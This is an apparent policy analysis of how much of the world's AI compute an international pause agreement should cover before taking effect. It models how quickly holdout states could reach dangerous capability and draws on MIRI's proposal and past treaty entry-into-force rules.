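The capability distance matters most. Halving it from 2 orders of magnitude to 1 cuts the time by a factor of seven. Holdouts with 5% of the chips cover 0.84 orders of magnitude by training a larger model, so research has to supply the other 1.16 if the distance is 2, but only 0.16 if it is 1. Because the time depends on a small difference between two uncertain numbers, a modest error in either can change it severalfold.

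The size of the frontier run, F, comes next, for the same reason. Making F ten times larger has the same effect as adding 1 to D. Overestimating F is more dangerous than underestimating it. With Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the 11 years fall to 2.6. With the estimate for Kimi K2.5, 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, holdouts could complete a run nearly 600 times as large, and the formula gives zero years. Zero is probably too low. Anthropic accuses Kimi's developer of training on Claude's outputs, and the compute saved that way would not carry over to a model stronger than Claude. But if signers take F from the largest known run, the formula may greatly overstate the number of years.

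If AI assistance makes research three times as fast, the research takes a third as long. Threefold is a moderate assumption. In Gan's scenario, research speeds up tenfold between automated coding and superhuman science. If the speed-up grows exponentially over that distance, covering it takes about 39% of the time it would take at the starting speed, which is an average speed-up of 2.6.

The rate of progress, g, changes the result by a factor of 2.7 between the two cases. The exponent has a smaller effect at 95% coverage, about 1.7-fold in either direction. The stock and the arithmetic precision matter least. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout, which doubles the speed of an H100, would cut less than three years from a developer's 11.

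This order changes with coverage. At 80%, a distance D of 1 gives no time at all, so D matters even more. At 99%, halving D only cuts the time from 39 years to 18, while raising the exponent from 0.33 to 0.67 increases it from 18 years to 85, because a small share raised to a slightly different power changes a lot. Signers who want a strict trigger should care most about research on how far people and AI systems can replace chips, while those considering a loose one should first find out how close the frontier is to danger.

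The exponent also matters to an argument about Plan A. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* includes the claim that chips built up under a deal would make an intelligence explosion 25 times as fast if the deal failed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. These multiples presumably treat speed as proportional to compute. Under the square-root rule they would be 5 and about 24. One objection, in a reply on the same page, is that some work takes time however many chips there are. For example, more chips do not shorten an experiment that needs a week to give a result. Strict proportionality should also make small holdouts less worrying, since an exponent of 1 gives them 48 years at 95% coverage in the 3-fold case.

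Signers can also be wrong about the outside share. Suppose they believe they have 99% coverage, but holdouts also have smuggled chips that the signers count as their own. If the number equals Epoch AI's median for smuggling into China, 660,000 H100e, the true outside share is 4.3%, and the 39 years fall to 12. The low end of Epoch AI's range gives 20 years and the high end gives 6. The same error would do much less harm to an 80% trigger, because stricter triggers depend more on an accurate count.

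### From the length of the pause to the coverage

Signers who know how long they want to pause can run the calculation backwards. The world's 20 million H100e could together complete a run 138 times the size of Grok 4's, so the largest tolerable share is the one that satisfies

D − log10(138 × s) = g × √s × T

T is the length of the pause in years. The share appears on both sides, so the equation has no simple solution, but trial and error solves it quickly. The table gives the coverage signers would need.

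| Length of pause | Distance 2, 3-fold case | Distance 2, 20-fold case | Distance 1, 3-fold case | Distance 1, 20-fold case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 63% | 81% | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| 3 years | 82% | 93% | 96.2% | 98.0% |
| 10 years | 94.5% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 99.4% |

If the danger is two orders of magnitude away, an 80% trigger is about right for a one-year pause and a little too loose for a three-year one. A 95% trigger is enough for three years in both cases, and for ten only if methods improve slowly. If the danger is one order of magnitude away, an 80% trigger is too loose for every pause length in the table, and a 95% trigger is enough only for a one-year pause in the 3-fold case.

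In the formula, tripling the speed of research has the same effect as tripling the length of the pause. For a one-year pause, signers can therefore use the three-year row to allow for a threefold speed-up from AI, or to apply the safety factor of three that the LessWrong essay on breakout time recommends.

A larger world stock raises the required coverage. With 50 million H100e, the stock projected for the end of 2026, a three-year pause at a distance of 2 needs 90% coverage in the 3-fold case and nearly 96% in the 20-fold case, compared with 82% and 93% with 20 million. The requirement rises because the same percentage in holdouts' hands amounts to more chips, while the frontier run in the formula stays the same size. If the frontier run has grown tenfold by then, the requirement falls below the figures for 20 million.

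None of these thresholds includes time for signers to react. That is acceptable under the deadline criterion, because the pause ends before holdouts arrive. Under the response criterion, signers should replace T with detection time plus response time plus a margin.

### Separate holdouts and busy chips

The formula treats all holdouts as one developer. If ten unconnected holdouts split a 5% outside share equally, each would need 64 years in the 3-fold case and 24 in the 20-fold case. A holdout with half of that share would need 19 years and 7 years. Pooling is plausible within a country, since a government can order its companies to work together. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a national project in the United States could bring forward the growth of training runs by about two years. Pooling between rival governments is much less likely,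 so signers can reasonably run the formula for the largest single holdout and treat the pooled result as the worst case.

A pooled 5% is still a lot. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 and 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, so holdouts with 1 million would have about as much computing power as one of the leading laboratories. The formula puts their speed at 22% of the whole world's. They may do better, because the world's progress comes from rival laboratories that duplicate much of each other's work.

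Most chips serve customers, so how long holdouts take depends partly on whether they keep serving them. The base case assumes that holdouts use the usual share of their chips for research, then use all of them for the final training run. Suppose the usual share is 20%, the split that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has suggested as a rule for companies, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). With 95% coverage, in the 3-fold case, a holdout that kept serving customers during the final run would have a fifth as many chips for it and would take 17 years instead of 11. A holdout that stopped serving customers altogether would have five times as much research compute and would take just under five years. In the 20-fold case, the time ranges from 1.8 to 6.4 years.

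A government that believed it was racing for superintelligence would probably make its people go without chatbots. The lower figures therefore apply to a determined state, and the higher ones to a country whose companies carry on business as usual.

### A holdout that starts behind

The formula starts every holdout at the frozen frontier. The best Chinese developers are four to ten months behind it and most other countries much further. Gan gives a way of turning such a lag into the time needed to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If u is the ratio of what the follower gains by diffusion to what it gains by its own research on the day the leader stops, the catch-up time is the lag multiplied by

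(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

A follower that is six months behind and gets 80% of its progress from the leader has a u of about 4 and a multiplier of 2, so it needs a year to close the gap. A follower that does most of its own research has a multiplier close to 1. Gan also calculates that a follower with as many chips as the leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months.

With a multiplier of 2, a lag of four to ten months adds 8 to 20 months to the times in the formula. This matters a great deal for an 80% trigger, since holdouts that have caught up need only 1 to 2.6 years for the rest, but it hardly matters for a 99% trigger. A loose trigger could therefore be adequate for a short pause if every holdout starts well behind, though signers would be relying on a lead they had stopped extending.

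The final training run adds another 100 days, which the formula also leaves out. For results under a year, this is a large correction.

### New chips and worn-out chips

At 95% coverage, growth in the holdouts' stock of chips matters about as much as the capability distance, which is the most important input in the sensitivity table. At 99%, it matters far more. The formula keeps that stock constant, but the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). If holdouts could keep buying chips fast enough to match that growth, their largest run would grow by half an order of magnitude a year, several times what their research would add, and their research would speed up as well.

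The table shows the 3-fold case with a distance of 2. The 15% column uses the growth rate projected for China's stock under a complete cut-off. The last column assumes 10% of the chips fail each year and nobody replaces them.

| Coverage at the start | Stock constant | Stock grows 3.3-fold a year | Stock grows 15% a year | 10% fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.6 years | 0.7 years | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |
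| 95% | 11 years | 1.7 years | 6.0 years | never |
| 99% | 39 years | 2.9 years | 13 years | never |

A chip cut-off matters more than the last few percentage points of coverage, because a 99% trigger without a cut-off gives signers about as much time as an 80% trigger with one. Growth of 3.3-fold a year is a high assumption, since a pause would probably reduce demand and sales have recently grown more slowly. But even at 2.5-fold a year, signers would have about three and a half years if holdouts started with 1% of the chips.

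Chip failure did little to contain a holdout that was still catching up, because copying can improve its methods threefold a year or more. It can stop a holdout beyond the frontier from ever getting there, because progress is much slower. A holdout with 5% of the chips improves its methods only about 1.3-fold a year, and one with 1% only about 1.1-fold. Losing a tenth of its chips each year cancels the gain almost completely for the holdout with 1%. For the one with 5%, the loss at first offsets less than half of the gain, but its research slows as chips fail. After about 16 years it starts to fall back, having covered about 0.4 orders of magnitude of the 1.16 it needs. In the 20-fold case, holdouts with 5% do get there, after 5.6 years. Smuggled chips or good repair work would also make it possible to get there.

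Measuring a holdout's computing power as a share hides this growth. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a deliberately generous projection in which Huawei's output of AI chips rises from 800,000 in 2025 to 4 million in 2027, while the computing power of that output falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. Under a trigger based on shares, China would count as less of a threat in 2027 than in 2025, although its chips could complete a larger run.

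The same growth affects signers if their agreement fails. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo expects a race that resumes after some years of a deal to start with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the race the deal interrupted. Plan A includes an arrangement for destroying new data centres if the deal fails, but it would not cover a holdout's data centres.

### Harder ideas and sudden new methods

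Holding g constant assumes that AI assistance exactly makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. Without that help, and with a return to research of 1, holdouts in the 3-fold case would need longer, about 5 years at 80% coverage, 55 at 95% and several hundred at 99%. Most signers want a pause because AI might automate research, so they cannot count on it being of little help.

An unexpected discovery, however, would shorten the time holdouts need to reach the danger point. The transformer alone reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold (0.86 orders of magnitude). A similar discovery by holdouts would cut the remaining time at 95% coverage from 11 years to under 3 in the 3-fold case, and from 39 to 21 at 99%. At 80%, it would take them past the danger point immediately.

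Some jumps come from correcting a mistake. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says developers trained language models with the wrong balance between model size and data until 2022, when researchers published a better rule, Chinchilla scaling. One possible reason it gives for the delay is that the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large. If so, holdouts with few chips would also have been slow to notice it, but they could apply such a correction as soon as someone else published it.

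A more extreme possibility is a method that learns as efficiently as a person. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* argues that a human brain runs on about one petaFLOP per second, roughly the speed of a single H100, so a hidden project with 1.5 million H100e could run an enormous number of brain-like systems. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, and nobody knows how to build such a system. If someone did, D would no longer be a meaningful measure of distance, and no coverage share below 100% would be safe.

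Scher and colleagues point out that steady progress would give plenty of warning that an agreement was becoming unstable, while a jump might give little. The chance of a jump also grows with the length of the pause. If holdouts had a 2% chance each year of a discovery as large as the transformer, the risk would be about 6% over a three-year pause, 20% over the 11 years that the formula gives for 95% coverage, and more than half over the 39 years for 99%. The 2% is invented, but with any constant yearly chance, the longest times in the comparison are the least trustworthy.

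## Choosing a number: who holds a veto, and what other treaties did

For a three-year pause, the required coverage under the formula ranges from 82% to 98%, depending on how far away the danger is and how fast methods improve. A treaty has to name one figure, and small changes within that range determine which governments must join before the pause can start. Negotiators will probably argue more about that than about the formula.

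### Whose signature each figure requires

A state can block a pause by itself if it holds more of the world's compute than the treaty allows outside it. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates that the United States holds about 72% of the world's compute, China 10% and everyone else 18%.

| Trigger | States that can block it alone | What the United States and China would still need from the other states' 18 points |
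|---|---|---|
| 80% | United States | Nothing |
| 90% | United States, possibly China | 8 points |
| 95% | United States, China | 13 points |
| 99% | United States, China, any state with more than 1% | 17 points |

The United States could meet an 80% trigger with China, or without China if its partners supplied 8 percentage points, but the pause would then start without the strongest competitor. A 95% trigger would require China, but it would also require most of the other countries, and any group of them holding more than 5% could block it. Whether a 90% trigger would require China depends on how chips are counted. By ChinaTalk's figures, China has 9% of the chips if only those on its territory count, and 14% if those its companies rent abroad count too.

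Counting compute by the owner's nationality changes the table more. Five American technology companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and xAI held roughly another 3%. With the smaller American cloud companies, the total may come close to 80%. The US government could then meet an 80% trigger almost by itself, by ordering its own companies to stop, but Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain only six months. If a chip counts only when the pause binds both its owner and its host country, the American share falls to between 43% and 72%, and other governments would again have to join to meet the trigger. Without a counting rule, an 80% trigger therefore leaves open whether the treaty requires a coalition.

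China could also lose its veto without losing any chips. It is projected to have 2.7 million H100e at the end of 2026, about 5.4% of a world stock of 50 million. If signers cut off its supply, it would have about 3.6 million two years later, only 1.8% of the 200 million that the AI Futures Project expects by then. If governments chose a 95% threshold to ensure that China took part, the condition could then be met without China, even though it would have twice as many chips as at the end of 2025.

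### One large holdout or ten small ones

How soon a holdout could reach the danger point depends on how the outside chips are divided, as well as on their total share. In the 3-fold case, the formula implies that one holdout with 5% of the chips would take 11 years, while each of ten unconnected holdouts with 0.5% would take 64.

The ten could shorten that time without pooling their chips. If they published everything they learned, their combined research would match that of one holdout with 5%, though each would still have only a tenth of the chips for its final run. The formula then gives about 20 years in the 3-fold case and 7 in the 20-fold case, so sharing methods alone would close most of the gap between ten small holdouts and one large one. Signers should therefore count holdouts that exchange methods or rent each other chips as nearly a single holdout. Having ten holdouts instead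 of one also means more governments to watch, more places for researchers to move to and more chances of a lucky discovery.

Capping the computing power of the largest holdout addresses the danger better than capping the total outside the pause. Applying the coverage needed for a three-year pause to the 20 million H100e of 2025 gives the following limits for one holdout acting alone.

| Capability distance and rate of progress | Largest stock one holdout could have |
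|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude, 3-fold a year | 3.6 million H100e |
| 2 orders of magnitude, 20-fold a year | 1.4 million H100e |
| 1 order of magnitude, 3-fold a year | 760,000 H100e |
| 1 order of magnitude, 20-fold a year | 400,000 H100e |

China had 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, which exceeds the cap in three of the four cases. A country with 1% of the world's chips, or 200,000, is below the cap in all four. Every state above the cap has to sign before the pause begins, so the cap determines which states are required. On these figures, they would include the United States, China and perhaps one or two others.

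Unlike a percentage, such a cap doesn't loosen as the world builds more chips, and it requires intelligence agencies to have good estimates for only a handful of countries. But it shares the formula's weaknesses. It assumes that the holdout's stock stays constant, so it works only with a chip cut-off, and that the holdout's researchers are as good as the leaders', which is too pessimistic for most countries. Signers would also want a looser limit on all holdouts' combined stock, in case small holdouts pooled their chips.

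A compute share also doesn't reflect the importance of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. They have few AI chips by world standards, so a 95% trigger could probably be met without any one of them. But if these states didn't join, signers would struggle to keep chips away from anyone.

### MIRI's case for starting without everyone

The argument that a pause can work without every country joining rests on those supply-chain states. MIRI makes this argument in a post answering the objection that countries outside an agreement would build superintelligence themselves. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design most AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all the processors, in only a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate high-bandwidth memory. MIRI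 argues that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, countries outside it would have almost no chance of matching the best chips.

Monitoring members' chips would also stop outsiders from training on them through the cloud. MIRI adds technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members to the incentives and export controls in its draft agreement. Countries that stayed out would face restrictions on raw materials and import bans on their AI services.

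MIRI is frank about what non-members could do. Besides building superintelligence on purpose, they could:

- give companies in member states somewhere to hide forbidden research;
- attract researchers, a few of whom could matter a great deal;
- release a model stronger than anything legal inside the coalition, so that merely running it becomes dangerous;
- improve chips and algorithms until much smaller clusters are enough;
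- undercut member companies that bear the cost of compliance, which would then lobby their governments to leave or not to join.

Monitoring outsiders is also a burden, and it falls hardest on the first members, who have the most outsiders to monitor and the fewest partners to share the work. MIRI expects this to deter small countries in particular. A rule that counts member countries as well as chips would help, even if the extra members had almost no compute.

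A dash by one outsider could also break up the coalition. Members with their own chips might abandon the agreement and join the race if they were unsure whether they could stop the project in time.

MIRI concedes that a pause without global coverage cannot fully remove the risk, since one reckless project outside it is enough. It accepts that better algorithms developed outside the coalition could, in the extreme, cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, though it thinks a country with few chips would need many years to do this. It says the longer governments wait, the harder the agreement becomes to enforce. Ideally, it wants membership at least as wide as that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties.

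The argument is persuasive for countries with few chips and no chip industry. It is much less persuasive for a pause without China, because MIRI counts China as a founding member and considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join. A cut-off also limits future supply but not existing stocks. The historical comparison is weaker than MIRI suggests. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how the world can deal with a country that seeks a forbidden technology, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building its bomb.

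So MIRI's case supports a trigger that names the necessary states, which are the United States, China and those that control the chip supply chain, but it does not by itself support any particular percentage, such as 80% or 95%.

### How other treaties set their triggers

Governments have used percentages, head counts and lists of names, often in combination.

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Outcome |
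|---|---|---|
| Whaling convention, 1946 | Six countries, including five named ones | In force in 1948 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three named countries and forty others | In force in 1970 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Eleven ratifications, covering two-thirds of 1986 world consumption | In force in January 1989 |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty, 1996 | 44 named countries | Not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | In force in February 2005 |
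| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 55 parties with an estimated 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | In force in November 2016 |

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the closest model for a coverage share. Its entry-into-force clause, UNEP's *Article 16*, set a start date of 1 January 1989 or, if the conditions had not been met by then, ninety days after they were. Governments met both conditions in time. The coverage share was based on consumption in a fixed past year, so no country could change its weight by buying or producing more before the treaty took effect. An AI treaty could do the same with a census of chips on a given date, which would keep China from losing its veto as chip stocks changed. But the chip stock grows so fast that the weights would soon be out of date. A fixed census would suit the entry trigger, with a separate cap on each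 holdout's current stock.

The clause gives no reason for two-thirds, and the Kyoto and Paris clauses give none for 55%. But 55% was low enough that no single country could block either climate treaty. A country would have needed more than 45% of the industrialised group's emissions to block Kyoto on its own, and the largest emitter, the United States, had about 36%. Even China and the United States together, with about 38% of world emissions, could not have stopped Paris from entering into force. The same design would not work for compute, because the United States holds 72% of it and would have a veto under any trigger above 28%.

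Kyoto also shows how a treaty can give one country a veto that nobody planned. After the United States refused to ratify, the remaining countries accounted for about 64% of the relevant emissions. Russia had 17.9%, according to *Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (2003), so without Russia the others could reach only about 46%, too little for the treaty to take effect. When that paper was written, countries with 43.9% of the emissions had ratified and were waiting for Russia. The protocol took effect more than seven years after governments adopted it.

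The Paris Agreement entered into force less than a year after it was adopted. Each government sets its own target under the agreement, so joining committed it to little. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, makes the same point about the 1992 climate convention, which nearly every country joined and which had perfect compliance because it did not require anyone to cut emissions. A pause would require its members to give up a lead in a technology they consider decisive, so the speed of Paris is a poor guide to how soon governments would meet the conditions for a pause to take effect.

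The test-ban treaty shows the risk of a long list. It cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, so each of them has a veto. The drafters chose these states for their capability, listing those that had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, the United States and China signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Treaties with shorter lists did take effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty named only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and it took effect while France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, were still outside.

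The test ban has been of some use even though it has not taken effect. Between 1998 and 2023 only North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, and governments built the monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. Signers of an AI agreement could likewise register their chips and restrict exports before it took effect.

Copying any of these percentages would be a mistake. A climate treaty covering 55% of emissions still does some good, but a pause covering 55% of compute would leave outsiders with 9 million of the 20 million H100e, and a single outsider could do all the damage the pause was meant to prevent.

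### Why a high threshold attracts members and invites hold-ups

Economists have studied minimum-participation clauses mainly in environmental treaties, where each country benefits from the others' efforts but would rather not contribute itself. *International Climate Change Agreements*, part of an assessment by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, explains the mechanism. If a treaty needs k countries to take effect and fewer than k − 1 have joined, the next country to sign takes on no obligations and changes nothing. If exactly k − 1 have joined, the next signature brings the treaty into force, so that country's decision matters to everyone.

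A participation threshold can deter free riding, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of ten similar states gains 1 unit of safety for every state that pauses, but loses 4 units by pausing itself. Without a threshold, nobody pauses, because a state would lose 4 to gain 1. With a threshold of ten, the pause starts only if all ten sign. A state that expects the others to sign then gains 10 − 4 = 6 by signing and nothing by refusing, so all ten have a reason to sign.

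But the threat may be a bluff. If one state refuses, the other nine would each gain 5 units by going ahead without it, so they would probably change the rule. The state that refused would then get 9 units without joining, instead of the 6 it would have had as a member. In this example the threat is believable only at about five members, because if one of the five left, the other four would gain nothing by continuing. The IPCC concludes that the threat is not credible in the vast majority of cases. It adds that treaties usually end up with more members than their threshold requires, so the clause probably helps states coordinate more than it gives them an incentive to join.

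Others are more optimistic about the incentive. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, model countries that choose the threshold themselves before the treaty forms. They find that the threshold holds together a partial coalition, which helps explain why countries tempted to free ride accept such clauses. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) treats the clauses as a remedy for uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. But *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) notes that although almost all environmental treaties have such a clause, little is known about how well it promotes cooperation.

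The threat to call off an agreement if a large state stays out is more credible for an AI pause than for a climate treaty. When one country keeps burning coal, the others' emissions cuts still help. If a country with China's chips and researchers kept developing AI, the others would lose much of the benefit of pausing, so they really would call it off. They would not do so over a state with half a per cent of the chips. A threshold can therefore put pressure on the few states whose absence would ruin the pause, but almost none on the rest, which is another reason to keep the list of required states short and win over small states by other means.

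The trigger's effect also depends on how governments see the danger. Barrett is pessimistic about climate treaties, but he describes an exception. If crossing some line meant certain catastrophe for every country, as with an asteroid strike, states would out of self-interest keep an agreement not to cross it. A government that believes superintelligence would kill everyone has the same motive, and needs the trigger only as assurance that others have stopped. A government that sees superintelligence as a prize has a stronger reason to stay out than any climate free rider, because everyone else's pause improves its chance of being first. The trigger is therefore least effective with the governments that signers most need it to bring in.

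A pivotal state can also demand concessions. After the United States left Kyoto, Canada and Japan would ratify only if they received generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land. Barrett concludes that this concession raised participation but reduced the treaty's effect. Russia had already received an emissions allowance so large that its 2005 emissions were 28.7% below it. In an AI treaty, a pivotal state might demand an exemption for a national laboratory, a higher limit on training runs or the right to keep some chips unmonitored. Under a 99% trigger, any state with slightly more than 1% of the chips could make such a demand, and granting it could easily do more harm than leaving that state out.

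Conditional offers don't have a good record as bargaining tools either. Barrett recounts that the European Community proposed a carbon tax in 1992 if other rich countries adopted one, and dropped it when they refused. At Kyoto, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15% if others did the same, but ended up with a target of 8%.

The Montreal Protocol attracted members mainly by other means. It barred members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals, or products containing them, with non-members. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market open to outsiders shrank as more countries joined, until staying out made little sense. Barrett points out that members never had to impose the ban. The threat was credible because carrying it out would have protected their own industries from competitors still using the chemicals. Rich countries also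 paid poorer members' costs through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

A chip cut-off also both punishes a holdout and slows its research, and it costs the sellers little while chips are in short supply. It works from the day states sign, even if they have not met the trigger, so it can press holdouts to join in a way the threshold cannot. A cut-off would hurt China least because China has its own chip factories, so its signature belongs on the list.

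### What each mistake costs

If the trigger is too low, signers stop while capable holdouts continue, and there may be little time before those holdouts reach the danger point. Signers could notice the mistake and resume, but a holdout that reached that point first could do irreversible damage.

If the trigger is too high, the race continues while governments negotiate. Suppose signers wait for 95% of chips to be covered instead of 80%, and this takes one more year. In that year methods improve threefold, the improvements reach the holdouts, and the holdouts' chips grow 2.5-fold along with everyone else's. Holdouts with 5% of the chips would have had to cover 1.16 orders of magnitude through research. After the extra year only about 0.29 remain, which takes them 2.7 years. An 80% trigger met a year earlier would have given signers 2.6 years, so the wait uses up almost all the benefit of the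 stricter rule. If methods improve twentyfold a year, the holdouts have no gap left to cover after the wait, and the pause gains signers no time.

That comparison assumes the stricter trigger is eventually met. If it is half as likely to be met, it is the better choice only if the pause it starts is worth more than twice as much. The pause may be worth that much if the danger is near, because an 80% pause would then protect against almost nothing. If the danger is further off and governments want only one year, 80% is roughly enough and the stricter trigger mostly adds delay.

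A trigger set too high is also hard to repair. Until it is met, governments have no treaty in force to amend, and the states with a veto have no reason to give it up. If the trigger is too low, members still have a working agreement, which they can tighten by recruiting more states, cutting chip supplies or shortening the pause. This is a reason to accept a lower total and start sooner, provided the few most capable states have joined. Without them, a loose trigger is worse than waiting.

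Coverage can also fall after the pause begins. The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, as *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes, and the agreement continued without the world's second-largest emitter. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end just because its membership drops below the number needed for entry into force, unless its text provides otherwise. That default would be dangerous for a pause, since the remaining members would still be bound after a major developer left. A conditional pause needs a condition for staying in force as well as one for starting, so that members' duties lapse or change if a required state withdraws.

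### Warning signs during a pause

Signers can't properly check coverage until the pause has started. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor every site above 10,000 H100e from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Reaching clusters as small as 16 H100e would take two years. If inspectors keep finding large undeclared clusters in member states after the first hundred days, the original count overstated coverage and probably also undercounted chips in non-member states, where inspectors don't go.

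The clearest sign that the threshold is too loose would be a holdout matching the frozen frontier early. A well-equipped follower should need roughly four to ten months, or up to twice that if it depended heavily on copying the leaders. A follower that takes two months has more chips, better researchers or better methods than signers assumed. Beyond the frontier, holdouts with 5% of the chips should improve their methods only about 1.3-fold a year under the formula's 3-fold case. If tests of their released models suggest the yearly gain is 2-fold, signers should recalculate with the 20-fold figures. Even before any model appeared, new power lines, growing data centres and a steady flow of researchers to one country would suggest the threshold is too loose.

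Signers can measure some of this themselves. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would test models that members train within the permitted limits, to learn how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. If that capability rises quickly despite the ban on research, the holdouts' chips have become at least that much more dangerous. MIRI's version lets this body change the compute limits immediately when delay would be a security risk. The change lasts for 30 days unless the governing council objects. The full review conference meets only every three years, which is a longer interval than the formula allows at 80% coverage.

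It is harder to tell whether a threshold was too strict. If every holdout is still far below the frozen frontier after two years, signers might conclude that they gave up too much to get the last few members, or that the pause can safely last longer. But Gan's scenario also predicts slow early progress for a developer that is about to automate its research. Signers should relax only if the holdouts have few chips as well as poor results.

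Under the same draft, a state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, and during that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them unusable. This rule deliberately prevents members from leaving to race a holdout. If members later decide the threshold was too low, they would have to stop the holdout through sanctions, sabotage or force. Deciding to start with a given state outside therefore also means deciding what members would be prepared to do to it.
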